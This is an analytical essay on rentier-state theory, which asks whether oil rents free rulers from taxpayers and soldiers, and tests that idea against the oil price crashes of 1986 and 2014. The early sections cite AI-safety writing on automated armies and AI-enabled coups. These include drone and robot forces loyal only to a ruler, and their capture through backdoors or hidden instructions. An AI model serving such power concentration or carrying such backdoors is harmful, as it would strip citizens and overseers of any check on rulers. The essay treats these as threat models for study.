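# Rent-funded rulers, automated enforcement and the evidence of commodity price crashes

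## What is the claim, and what would test it?

Most governments get their money mainly by taxing the people they rule. Some hardly need to, because they sell oil, gas or minerals abroad and live on the proceeds. Economists call this kind of income rent, and political scientists call a state that lives on it a rentier state. Since the 1980s, scholars, especially those who study the Middle East, have argued that people who pay almost no tax demand less of a say in government. Even a ruler with oil money has needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or go home when their pay stops. Some writers on drones and artificial intelligence now argue that the ruler might no longer need them if machines could watch, identify and use force against people.

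The argument assumes that the oil money keeps coming, so the nearest thing to a test is the times when it did not. The price of oil fell by well over half in 1986 and again between 2014 and 2016, and in a few cases exports have stopped altogether.

### Terms

Rent is the income from selling a natural resource above its cost of production. The state collects it without taxing its people's work. In *Oil price shocks and military expenditure*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Tian calculates oil rent as the value of crude production at world prices minus the total cost of production. For example, a barrel that costs $10 to produce and sells for $100 yields $90 of rent. If the price drops to $30, the rent drops to $20, so a 70 percent fall in price cuts rent by 78 percent. For a country whose oil costs $25 a barrel to produce, the same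 fall in price cuts rent by 93 percent.

A rentier state draws much of its revenue from rents paid by foreign buyers. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) set out four conditions that later writers still use. Rent predominates in the economy, it comes from abroad, only a few people produce it while the rest distribute or spend it, and the government is its main recipient. The foreign origin matters because citizens can pay rent to one another only if the domestic economy is productive, whereas foreign rent can support a state with very little domestic production. Iraq is a present-day example, with crude oil making up 97 percent of exports and 90 percent of state income, according to Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*. Oil extraction employs few Iraqis, and the government employs about 40 percent of the workforce.

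The coercive apparatus is the army, police, intelligence services and militias that a ruler uses against domestic opponents. In *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, Bellin (2004) argues that its strength is the main reason so few governments in the region had become democracies. She counts about 21 men under arms per thousand people in Saddam Hussein's Iraq, compared with 6 in France. Iraq's elite units were overwhelmingly Sunni.

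Automated enforcement means that machines carry out surveillance, identification and the use of force, with few or no people involved. A camera network that alerts a police officer does not qualify if the officer decides whether to make an arrest. The clearest example, still hypothetical, is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots, designed to be totally loyal, and uses them to suppress uprisings.

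### The claim in four steps

1. Rent replaces taxes. Foreign buyers fund the state, so the ruler does not need a share of what the population earns.
2. Rent pays for force. The same money buys an army and a police force strong enough to hold the population down.
3. Machines replace the people who apply the force.
4. So neither taxpayers nor soldiers can make the ruler bargain by withholding something. He no longer needs the taxpayers' money or the soldiers' obedience.

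The first two steps come from the study of oil states, and the third from writing about drones and AI. The Quartz essay *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* comes close to joining them. It points to Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, where governments make their money from natural resources instead of human labor and put great effort into preventing revolt, and raises the question of what those countries will look like once repression gets cheaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also contains both halves of the reasoning. It argues that states have historically needed citizens for taxes and military service, and that rentier states show how a government gains autonomy when one of those needs weakens. It adds that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can question or refuse orders.

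Step three would free a ruler from an old dilemma. According to an article in The American Prospect (2012), a dictator who doesn't use soldiers for repression is vulnerable to the masses, but relying on them makes him vulnerable to the soldiers. Machines could, in principle, let him repress the masses without soldiers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders fully replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them.

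The conclusion is only that the ruler would no longer face opponents who get concessions by withholding money or labor. That would not make the ruler safe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that someone could take over an automated army through a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack.

### The missing premise

All four steps require the revenue to continue, though this condition is unstated. A ruler who no longer depends on taxpayers depends instead on foreign customers and on a price that he usually does not set. Those customers have no political demands to make of him, but they can still pay him half as much next year if the price falls.

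The classical idea of rent already implies the weakness. Beblawi quotes Adam Smith as saying that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent is the effect of a high price. Rent therefore falls when the price falls. Daoud calls rentier income "notoriously volatile" and recalls that in 2015 Saudi Arabia was on course to run out of money within two years. He also finds that the Gulf governments, taken together, needed a higher oil price to balance their budgets in 2024 than in 2016.

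A ruler whose rent collapses can respond in several ways, which affect the claim differently. He can live on his fiscal buffer, meaning reserves, sovereign wealth and whatever he can borrow. If the buffer outlasts the slump, the premise has failed for a while and not much follows. He can tax his people, which reverses step one by giving them something to withhold again. He can spend less on force, which puts step two in doubt, and also step three if the machines cost money to buy and run. Or he can find another rent, an option Daoud thinks outsiders underrate. Daoud counts canal tolls, foreign aid and land sales as rents alongside oil, and notes that Egypt sold a stretch of its coast in 2024 to investors led by an Abu Dhabi fund for $35 billion, while regional wars were driving ships away from the Suez Canal.

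A price crash is a fall in the world price large and lasting enough to force changes in an exporter's budget. It is a good test of the premise because, for most exporters, it comes from outside, so the ruler's own troubles at home did not cause it. It also hits many exporters in the same months, so if one regime breaks down and another does not, the price alone cannot explain the difference. An export stoppage, where a country cannot ship or sell its oil at any price, is a harsher test, but its results are harder to interpret because the war or sanctions that stopped the oil do damage of their own. The two kinds of shock can also overlap. Iraq lost oil fields to the Islamic State just as the price was falling, and Tian does not think the available figures can separate the two effects on Iraq's military budget.

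### The crashes of 1986 and 2014

The 1986 oil price crash followed a long decline. High prices in the 1970s had cut demand and brought new producers into the market, and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), the exporters' cartel, had been holding back output to support the price. Saudi Arabia held back the most, cutting its production by more than 60 percent from the 1979 level. According to Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, the Saudis and their neighbors then gave up on partners who ignored their quotas and pursued market share instead. Between August 1985 and mid-1986, OPEC output rose by about a quarter. Many members also adopted "netback" pricing, which tied the price of crude to the price of refined products and guaranteed refiners a margin, giving them good reason to take more oil. The price fell from about $26 a barrel in 1985 to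 $12 in July 1986. Other accounts give a steeper drop because they measure from peak to trough. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* reports a fall from $32 to below $10, and Penn State's *The “Good Sweating”, How Low Can It Go?* reports that West Texas crude fell from $31.75 in November 1985 to $10.

The second crash followed four years of prices around $105 a barrel, which then halved between June 2014 and January 2015 (Baffes, Kose and colleagues, 2015, *The Great Plunge in Oil Prices*). By GlobalCapital's figures, oil reached its low in February 2016 at under $30, down from $108. The World Bank puts the whole fall at 70 percent, one of the three largest since the Second World War and the longest-lasting since 1986. American shale producers had become much more efficient and were pumping far more oil, OPEC again stopped defending the price, and fears of disruption in the Middle East and elsewhere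 eased. Weaker demand added to the fall from mid-2015, but Stocker, Baffes and colleagues (2018) still judged supply to be the main trigger.

A crash in price need not cause an equal crash in revenue, because revenue also depends on how many barrels a country sells. In 1986 Saudi Arabia's price halved, but its output rose so much that Gately finds its revenue only slightly down, while OPEC as a whole lost heavily. The larger Saudi loss came between 1981 and 1985, when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had the sharpest revenue declines in the cartel because they had cut output the most. A study that looks for the effects of lost oil money on the Saudi state in 1986 is therefore looking a few years too late. The 1986 crash was also not an outside shock to the Saudis, since they started it.

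Exporters also entered the two crashes in different financial shape. By 1983–85 OPEC's revenue was already less than half what it had been in 1980–81, so many members had had years to run down their savings before the worst of the first crash. The 2014 crash followed four years of high revenue, and some governments, including Algeria's and Kuwait's, had built up reserves. I expect the earlier crash to be the harder test, at least for countries that could not pump more oil.

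### Cut, unpaid, overthrown

A government can spend less on force, it can fail to pay the people who use that force, and the regime can fall. These outcomes can occur separately, but writers on oil and political stability often fail to distinguish them.

By Tian's figures, Saudi military spending fell 26 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2016, even though the country was fighting in Yemen, and the monarchy stayed in power. A cut of that size can fall on weapons orders or construction without any soldier going unpaid. Military budgets are only a rough guide to repression, because they fund foreign wars too. Tian is also careful about causation, because SIPRI's data show that military spending and the oil price move together in many exporting countries, but not that one drives the other.

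Failing to pay the armed forces is a more serious problem for a ruler. Bellin argues that when an army can no longer pay its recruits or guarantee arms and ammunition, the coercive apparatus "disintegrates from within," and that this happened across much of sub-Saharan Africa before the democratic transitions of the 1990s. In Algeria, by contrast, civil war ravaged the economy, but oil and gas rents kept coming in and the army always got its pay. Budget figures can hide an intermediate case, in which soldiers receive every paycheck on time but inflation makes them much poorer. This could have happened in South Sudan in 2016, when military spending rose by 76 percent in local prices but fell by 54 percent in constant dollars because inflation ran into the hundreds of percent.

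Regimes also fall while their forces are still able to fight. By Bellin's account, Iran's army was physically able to crush the protests in 1979, but many soldiers would not shoot at crowds who carried flowers and chanted religious slogans. Desertions and mutinies spread, and the shah's government fell after the chief of staff declared the army neutral. This was defection, in which members of the coercive apparatus refuse orders, desert or change sides. It led to regime breakdown, the end of a whole system of rule, whereas a palace coup would have replaced only the ruler. Strikes had by then shut down much of Iran's oil production, so the state's income was insecure, but Bellin attributes the army's collapse to the toll of mass killing rather than to missed wages. She treats fiscal health as one of four things that hold a coercive apparatus together, and none of them as necessary or sufficient.

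To test whether a regime depends on rent money, we need to know whether pay stopped during a price crash, who went unpaid, and what those people did next. The regime's survival or fall is not enough to show whether the money mattered.

### What the crashes cannot test

Both crashes hit regimes whose forces were made up of people. No automated army existed in 1986, and when the Quartz essay was written, what people called drones were remote-controlled weapons with human operators. Even in late 2025, Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) described skilled pilots in Ukraine flying drones from near the front, while autonomous swarms were still experimental.

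Past price crashes can therefore show whether rulers managed to keep paying for coercion when their income collapsed, but not how a force of machines would have behaved on the same reduced budget. Soldiers who miss a month's pay may stay out of loyalty or fear, or they may leave. Machines need no wages, but they do need power, parts and software, and nobody has watched a government try to keep a large armed fleet of them running through a slump. Iran in 1979 is the case that best suits the argument for automation, because machines might well have fired where the shah's conscripts would not. But it is also a poor guide to how machines would fare on a reduced budget, because the shah's problem was that his soldiers disobeyed, not that he couldn't pay them.

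## Do oil and mineral rents free a ruler from taxpayers?

The first step of the argument, that rent replaces taxes, goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by the economist Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy was mainly interested in development. Oil production had little to do with the rest of Iran's economy, and the country gave up almost nothing else to pump it, so the payments from abroad were close to pure gain. Mahdavy turned to politics only at the end, observing that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens becomes independent of them and has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace five decades of research back to that remark and doubt much of what followed.

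### From foreign money to quiet citizens

The remark grew into a theory in the 1980s. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the rentier state with Beblawi in 1987, contrasted production states with allocation states. A production state depends on taxing what its people earn, so it has an interest in their earning more. An allocation state gets its income from abroad and only has to distribute it. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* quotes Luciani's claim that such a state needs no economic policy and that "all it needs is an expenditure policy."

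Beblawi reported that in the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil brought in more than 90 percent of budget revenue, while no more than 2 or 3 percent of the labor force worked in producing and distributing it. He described the budget of such a state as one-sided, a promise to spend money and hand out benefits while taking almost nothing in return. Other writers summarized the link between low taxes and weak political demands as "no representation without taxation," reversing the American colonists' slogan.

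The money also gives people a stake in the arrangement. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with market value, and Qatar and the Emirates did the same within a decade or two. Laws in the Gulf obliged foreign companies to sell through local agents, so a merchant family could grow rich on the right to sell one make of car. A citizen without land or an agency could usually get a government job. Citizenship itself became a source of income, because foreigners who wanted to practice a trade had to pay a national for the use of his name.

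Taxation and spending are separate parts of this argument. A ruler who needs taxes has to get people to declare their income and pay, and they can ask for something in exchange. A ruler with enough money can keep people content by spending, whether or not he taxes them. A price crash threatens that spending immediately, but it gives citizens the bargaining power of taxpayers only if the ruler turns to them for money.

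A ruler whose oil income collapses may find that he has no way to collect taxes. In *The Price of Wealth* (1997), Kiren Aziz Chaudhry describes how Saudi Arabia built up a tax bureaucracy before the oil boom and then dismantled much of it in the 1970s, when the government no longer needed the money. A government also learns from tax records who owns what, who employs whom and how much merchants sell, and the Saudi state lost much of that knowledge when it stopped collecting. A ruler can decree a new tax quickly, but training the staff and assembling the records takes years. He will be tempted by taxes that others collect for him, such as a deduction that large employers make from wages or a charge that shops add to the bill.

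### Ross's test

Chaudhry also complained that theories of the rentier state had far outpaced detailed case studies. Political scientists had worked mostly in the Middle East, where nearly every oil state was authoritarian, so they had few democratic oil states for comparison. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, widened the sample to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, the club of rich industrial countries.

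Fuel exports predicted lower scores. They lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in the mid-1990s. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. That fits the theory, because farm exports produce little rent, employ many people and mostly pay private growers. Oil also lowered scores more in poor countries. Ross calculated that a country of twenty million people that went from no oil exports to $10 billion worth a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

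These results concern oil in general. To isolate taxation, Ross added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. If oil makes governments less democratic by sparing them the need to tax, then countries that tax more should be more democratic, and oil should matter less once taxes are in the equation. Both turned out to be true. On his estimate, a government that gets 25 percentage points more of its revenue from these taxes scores half a point higher. But adding taxes shrank the oil effect by only 17 percent, so roughly five-sixths of it came from something else. Government consumption, his measure of spending, accounted for another 7 percent when he tested it separately. (He also tested whether oil pays for repression, which is a claim about soldiers more than taxpayers.)

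The tax effect was also brief. Ross had measured taxes one year before the democracy score. When he lengthened the gap to two or three years, the link between taxes and democracy faded, and he concluded that people respond to tax increases right away or not at all.

John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East, in the twentieth century or earlier, had led people to demand an account of how governments used the money. Predatory taxes had produced revolts, especially in the countryside. A ruler has reason to fear a tax revolt, but he may well respond by sending troops instead of offering the taxpayers a parliament.

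### Comparing a country with itself

Ross's main results rely heavily on comparisons between countries. Saudi Arabia has a great deal of oil and no national elections, while Costa Rica has elections and no oil, but the two differ in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), compared each country with its own past, using records that go back to 1800. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic after it starts to depend on oil income, or at least democratize more slowly than it otherwise would. They found no such pattern and concluded that there was no resource curse.

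The difference between the two designs comes down to one term in the equation. In its simplest form, Ross's model is

democracy = a + b × oil + other factors

with the same starting value *a* for every country. A model with country fixed effects gives each country its own *a*, which absorbs everything about it that stays constant, such as its geography or its colonial past. The estimate of *b* then rests only on changes within countries. Ross had tried this himself. He reports in a footnote that with fixed effects, oil stops being statistically significant, and so does every other variable except income and the country's previous score.

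This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. Countries that barely change add almost nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, and the Gulf monarchies were rich in oil and undemocratic for the whole period from 1971 to 1997. When even the variables for religion and OECD membership drop out, the model may have too little variation left to detect an effect. Haber and Menaldo's two centuries of data were meant to solve this problem by including the years before most countries had any oil income.

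Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, think those extra years caused a problem. They reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the two might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced curse since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign-owned companies took much of the rent. Then governments in developing countries gained control of it. Rent that goes to a foreign company cannot free a ruler from his taxpayers, so an average over two centuries consists mostly of years in which the mechanism could hardly have worked. Lall (2017) used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in the data and also found a negative relationship only after the wave of nationalizations in the 1970s. But the post-1980 result has not survived every re-analysis, and the matter isn't settled.

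Smith and Waldner argue that any political curse from oil falls overwhelmingly on the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers under long-standing dictatorships, democratized at the end of the last century, and oil revenue had arguably funded decades of Venezuelan democracy before that.

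They suspect that even the Arabian evidence partly reflects which states happened to survive. Small sheikhdoms without oil tended to be absorbed by larger neighbors, while several with oil stayed independent, so the data include several durable oil autocracies in the Gulf where there might have been one. To see how much this matters, they constructed an alternative history in which Saudi Arabia conquered its five eastern neighbors before 1950 and took over their oil. In the real data, which cover nearly sixty years, autocracies with more oil were less likely to break down in any given year, but in the alternative history this link was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

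This ingenious test shows less than it first appears to. For one of the two measures, oil income per head, the estimated effect fell by only about a fifth, from −0.038 to −0.030, and moved from just inside the conventional cutoff for statistical significance to just outside it. Merging away five of the countries that fit the theory best was bound to weaken the result. The global evidence seems to depend heavily on a handful of small monarchies, and it is unlikely to predict much about Gabon or Venezuela.

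The dispute between Haber and Menaldo and their critics matters less for the claim about rent-funded rulers than its intensity suggests, because it is about whether oil keeps countries undemocratic. A ruler who doesn't depend on taxpayers can still lose power to his officers or to a crowd, and elected governments can also fund themselves from oil. The studies therefore do not refute the first step, that rent can replace taxes, but they give little reason to think that replacing taxes is enough to keep an autocrat in office.

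### Kuwait, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Rulers with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently, which is hard to explain with any theory that starts from income. Between the fiscal years 2003/04 and 2007/08, Kuwait's government revenue nearly tripled, from $23 billion to $67 billion, and oil's share of it rose from 89 to 93 percent. Kuwaitis were still politically active, though such a theory would predict that they would grow quieter. Al Khouri (2008) reports in *Kuwait: Rentierism Revisited* that 70 percent of voters turned out for a lively parliamentary election in May 2008, and that parliament was calling ministers to testify about possible corruption. He suggests that plentiful money can make repression less necessary, which leaves room for democratic practices to develop.

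Gray contrasts Kuwait's activist parliament with the near-absence of democratic institutions in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and thinks the original theory explains the difference poorly. Before oil, Kuwait's merchants and political elite shared social origins, whereas a wide gap separated the two groups in Saudi Arabia. This may be part of the explanation. Kuwait's parliament was most active during an oil boom. In May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Oil was then selling for more than $80 a barrel, so the suspension did not coincide with a price crash.

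Gray thinks a Gulf ruler can avoid democracy but still has to be responsive. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled after 1980, and even the boom of 2003 to 2008 did not bring oil income per head back to its 1970s level. Official unemployment was around 11 percent, and the real figure was probably 15 to 20 percent or more. People who pay no income tax can still be angry about having no job, and ignoring them is risky even for a ruler who doesn't need their taxes.

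Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), asked why some oil states are generous to their people. If rent frees a ruler from needing his people's taxes, he has no financial reason to keep them healthy. Equatorial Guinea fits that prediction. Its rents per head have been similar to Oman's, but far more of its young children die. Neither government needed its people's taxes, but Oman's rulers faced a Marxist-led rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar in the 1960s and early 1970s. The rebels came to aim at overthrowing the monarchy, and the state responded with welfare as well as soldiers.

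Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. Threats of revolution against the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich countries. They found no such effect in countries without oil, which lacked the money to respond that way, or when rebels only wanted to secede. On this account, fear of revolt gives rulers of oil states a reason to look after their people, as the need for revenue is supposed to do elsewhere. The later steps of the argument therefore matter more than the first. A ruler with rent already has little reason to care about taxpayers, and if machines made revolt hopeless, he would also lose the fear that seems to have led Oman's government to build clinics.

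### Do crashes bring the taxpayers back?

If the theory is right, a ruler who again seeks revenue from his people should come under pressure to give them a say in government. The Gulf monarchies allow several tests of this, because they have turned to new taxes after each big fall in the oil price.

In January 1988, two years after the oil price crash, Saudi Arabia announced an income tax on foreign workers, then withdrew it within days after an outcry among them. Taxpayers had forced an oil-rich ruler to back down, though hardly in the way the theory describes, since they were not citizens and did not want a vote. They had bargaining power because they could leave and the kingdom depended on their skills, as it would have even with plenty of oil revenue.

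The next attempt at a new tax, which lasted, followed the oil price fall of 2014–16, when the Gulf states agreed on a common value-added tax (VAT), which businesses collect on what they sell. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced it in January 2018 at 5 percent. Within days the Saudi king granted state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month (about $267) to help with the cost of living, so citizens on the government payroll got back some or all of what they paid in VAT. In mid-2020, after the pandemic lowered oil prices again, the Saudi government ended the allowance and tripled VAT to 15 percent.

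The 2020 increase is about as clean a test of the tax effect as the Gulf offers, because it steeply raised the tax on nearly everyone's shopping, in a bad year, just as the compensation ended. No political concession followed. Saudi Arabia still has no elected national legislature, and its citizens have no vote on the budget. The government did loosen social rules in the years around the new tax. For example, it let women drive from June 2018, but just before the change took effect it arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. If Ross is correct that people respond to higher taxes right away or not at all, any response to the 2020 increase should have appeared long ago.

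Daoud, in a paper written in the fall of 2024 and published in May 2026, thinks the new taxes are too small to have changed the bargain. Taxes in the Gulf raise less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with over 15 percent in emerging markets and about 25 percent in advanced economies. He also notes that rulers have presented the new taxes carefully. The Saudi crown prince described them as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on services and salaries for citizens. Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices only for expatriates, and neither Kuwait nor Qatar had introduced VAT, though it was meant to cover the whole region.

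His reading rescues the theory, since people who pay little tax should not be expected to demand much. But it also makes the theory hard to refute. Nobody has said how much a government must collect before taxpayers start to matter, so any quiet country can count as undertaxed. Daoud does establish that Gulf rulers treat taxes as politically dangerous. They spread taxes thinly, aim them at foreigners where they can, and lose interest in them when oil prices recover.

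Oman has been just as cautious about income tax. The government first planned one for 2022 or 2023 to curb its deficit, then postponed it once oil prices rose. In June 2025 the sultan decreed a 5 percent tax on high earners, to begin in 2028. It will be the first personal income tax on citizens in the Gulf monarchies, and the small minority who pay it will include some of the people best placed to ask for something in return. They will have to pay it for a few years before anyone can observe whether they do.

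Jordan went further toward a real concession, even though it sells no oil. It depended on foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians working abroad, and both fell in the 1980s. Laurie Brand's study of the country, which Ross cites, links that fall to greater pressure for political representation. In April 1989 the government raised fuel prices and riots broke out. That November, the king held the first general election in 22 years. The rioters were protesting the loss of cheap fuel, so the case supports the idea that people accept being ruled in return for benefits, but it offers little evidence about taxpayers as such. It also shows what can happen when a government without large savings has to withdraw those benefits quickly.

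The strongest evidence that losing oil money leads to democracy comes from countries whose oil was running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 producers through at least ten years of falling output. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. Many countries democratized in the same decades for other reasons, so the paper also compares the 36 with the general trend and with their own trends before the peak. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen an average of 9 percentage points relative to those trends, and about 20 points among the larger producers.

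A price crash may not have the same effect as a permanent decline in production, even if it takes away as much money in a single year. A permanent decline forces the ruler to find another way to pay for the state, and lenders know it. After a price crash he still has the oil, so he can get by on his fiscal buffer and a modest sales tax and hope the price recovers before he has to offer voting rights.

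## Why does a ruler with oil money still depend on soldiers?

A ruler waiting out a low oil price needs his soldiers to stay with him until it recovers. Foreign buyers provide his income but won't guard him, so he depends on soldiers who can refuse orders, desert, or even arrest him and keep the oil money for themselves. He therefore has to spend part of his rent on keeping them loyal, beyond the cost of feeding and equipping them.

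### What loyalty costs

The price of loyalty depends on what the soldiers could gain by turning on him. Suppose a group of officers think a coup would succeed with probability q. Success would give them control of the state, which is worth V to them, and failure would bring a punishment that they would pay C to avoid. If w is the value of the pay and privileges they keep by staying loyal, a coup is a bad bet for them as long as

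w ≥ qV − (1 − q)C

If q is 0.4, V is 100 and C is 50, the right-hand side is 40 − 30, so the ruler has to offer at least 10. Oil gives him more money to offer, but it also makes seizing the state more rewarding. Nigerian officers overthrew General Yakubu Gowon in July 1975, during an oil boom, while he was at a summit in Uganda.

The effect of a price crash depends on how long people expect it to last. If the officers think oil will stay cheap forever, V might drop to 50. The right-hand side is then −10, and a coup isn't worth the risk even if the ruler offers them nothing. If they expect the price to recover in two years, V might drop only to 95. They still want 8, but the ruler's income this year has halved. On this reasoning, a slump that everyone expects to end is harder for the ruler to manage than a permanent one, unless he has savings to cover it.

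Officers don't really know q, and some of them care about things other than money. Pay had little to do, for example, with the refusal of Iranian conscripts to fire on crowds in 1979. Ordinary soldiers also face a different choice from their generals, since few privates can hope to run the country. They compare their pay with what they could earn elsewhere, and if they go unpaid they can use their weapons to rob people.

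### Ways of buying it

The simplest method is to pay well and hire widely. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending, including 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which ran the police. Oil was expensive that year, but a new policeman expects his salary for decades, whatever the oil price, so high pay in a boom commits the ruler to a large bill in the next slump.

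A ruler can also make coups harder by splitting his forces. Saudi Arabia has long had a National Guard alongside the regular army, with its own command and recruits drawn largely from tribes with old ties to the royal family. Plotters in one force then have to win over the other or defeat it. In ordinary years this is wasteful, because the ruler pays for two sets of commanders, bases and training, and forces that distrust each other tend to fight badly together. When revenue falls, he can pay one force and not the other, which a ruler with a single army cannot do, but this leaves thousands of armed men with a grievance.

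Foreigners may be more willing than locals to use force on a crowd because they have no relatives in it. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, has recruited many of its police from Pakistan, Yemen and Syria. These recruits serve for money and send much of it home, so a ruler who lets his currency lose value has to raise their pay or risk losing them.

A ruler may be able to borrow forces from his allies. When protesters occupied a roundabout in Bahrain's capital in 2011, Saudi Arabia sent 1,000 military personnel and the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police. Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, argues that their arrival intimidated the protesters and emboldened Bahrain's own forces, which cleared the site over the following days. The Gulf monarchies also set up a $20 billion fund to help Bahrain and Oman deal with dissent. Borrowed forces cost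 the borrower very little, but Saudi Arabia and the Emirates depended on oil income too. In a price crash, a small oil monarchy would be asking for help from neighbors that had just lost much of their own income. They might still send it, because in Clarke's account Saudi and Emirati leaders feared that a successful democracy nearby would encourage their own citizens to seek one.

Business privileges are the method best suited to years when oil revenue is low. A general who controls import licenses, building contracts or a mine has an income outside the defense budget. In February 2016, when the oil price reached its low, Venezuela's government created a military-run company for mining and oil services. Such a grant costs the treasury nothing at first, but the state later loses money through uncollected customs duties and badly run companies. An officer with his own income also has less reason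 to fear losing his salary. Privates don't usually get a share, so a ruler who relies on this method may satisfy his generals while his troops go hungry.

### Does oil money buy more force?

Ross, who had linked oil exports to lower democracy scores, also tested whether repression explained part of that link. He used US government estimates of military spending and troop numbers in just over 100 countries between 1985 and 1995. Countries that exported more oil spent a larger share of their national income on the military, but they did not have significantly more troops relative to their workforce. Exporters of other minerals spent less on the military than comparable countries, so the repression argument may not apply to copper or diamonds.

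He then added each measure to his equation for democracy. Countries with higher military spending were less democratic, though the result was barely significant even by a lenient test, and including spending shrank the oil effect by 6 percent. Countries with more troops were clearly less democratic. If oil hurt democracy by increasing troop numbers, including those numbers should have shrunk the oil effect, but it made the effect 7 percent larger.

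Together, these results suggest that oil states spend more per soldier. The extra money could go on wages, which might buy loyalty, or on fighter jets, which would do little to stop a mutiny. Ross's figures don't separate the two. He looked for signs that ethnic tensions within oil states explain their heavy spending and found none. The years he studied include much of the Iran–Iraq war and all of the war over Kuwait, when several of the largest exporters had good reasons to arm against their neighbors.

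Democracy scores also don't reliably show whether soldiers keep a ruler in power, because the score may not change when one general overthrows another. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) therefore records when each autocratic regime ended and what replaced it. Its data cover 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In an average year, 2.4 percent of autocracies gave way to a new autocracy and 2.2 percent to a democracy. Like Haber and Menaldo, Wright, Frantz and Geddes compared each country with its own past.

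When a country's oil income rose, its regime became less likely to lose power to rival autocrats, but its chance of becoming a democracy barely changed. Countries with more oil on average did democratize less often, but this comparison between countries has the weaknesses already described.

Their main estimate gives a rough forecast for a price crash. If a country's oil income halves, its yearly risk of a takeover by rival autocrats rises from the average of 2.4 percent to about 3.0 percent. A 70 percent fall raises the risk to about 3.6 percent, which over five years means a 17 percent chance of losing power this way instead of 11 percent. This calculation assumes that a fall in income does as much harm as an equal rise does good, which nobody has established. Still, it suggests that most regimes should survive even a severe crash, so a handful of survivors would be very weak evidence about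 whether the money mattered.

The causation may run the other way, because oil companies invest more in countries that look stable. In Angola, for example, oil income climbed after the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in 2002 and the long civil war ended. Wright and colleagues tried to correct for this by using only the part of oil income that could be predicted from a country's reserves five years earlier. The finding held up, but only narrowly. The estimate shrank a little and fell just short of statistical significance, though it became significant when they left out Libya or Chad, whose figures were unusual.

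They also found that dictatorships raised military spending when oil income rose, even after accounting for the number of troops. This fits the hint in Ross's figures that oil states spend more per soldier. In *How oil helps dictatorships survive* (Good Authority, 2014), a summary for general readers, they say that oil makes it easier to "purchase the military's support." This is a reasonable guess about why the regimes lasted, but they did not show that the spending itself prevented coups. Their count of takeovers also includes rebel victories and revolutions, such as Iran's in 1979, and excludes coups that changed the ruler but kept the regime. Data on more than 500 autocrats are consistent with deterrence. Leaders lasted longer after a resource discovery, mainly because opponents waited longer to attack them and less because the attacks failed.

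Data on 88 authoritarian countries between 1981 and 2006 partly explain when a ruler uses force and when he hands out money. The analysis measures repression by how often the state tortured, killed, imprisoned or abducted its opponents. Rulers responded to mass violence, such as guerrilla war, with more repression and more public spending, but in most versions of the analysis they responded to civil protest, such as strikes and demonstrations, with repression alone.

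Oil wealth made rulers spend more but did not make them noticeably more or less repressive. Benjamin Smith had reached a similar view of repression in 2004. Rulers with more oil spent more than others when threats were mild or moderate, but this difference disappeared as threats grew. When oil was cheap, from 1986 to 1999, oil wealth no longer went with higher spending, while rulers still answered violence with repression. In a slump, then, oil states seem to stop spending more than others but keep their police.

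The measure of spending is too broad to support the conclusion that oil states buy off their citizens instead of relying on soldiers. It counts nearly everything a government spends on current goods and services, including military wages, so a ruler who answered an uprising by doubling his soldiers' pay would appear to have spent money on the public. The measure of repression can also mislead, because a state that has thoroughly frightened its people may not need to torture many of them.

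Military budgets are a poor measure of how much a ruler pays to secure loyalty at home, because they include the cost of foreign wars and often leave out the police and intelligence services that deal with domestic opponents.

### Zaire's unpaid army

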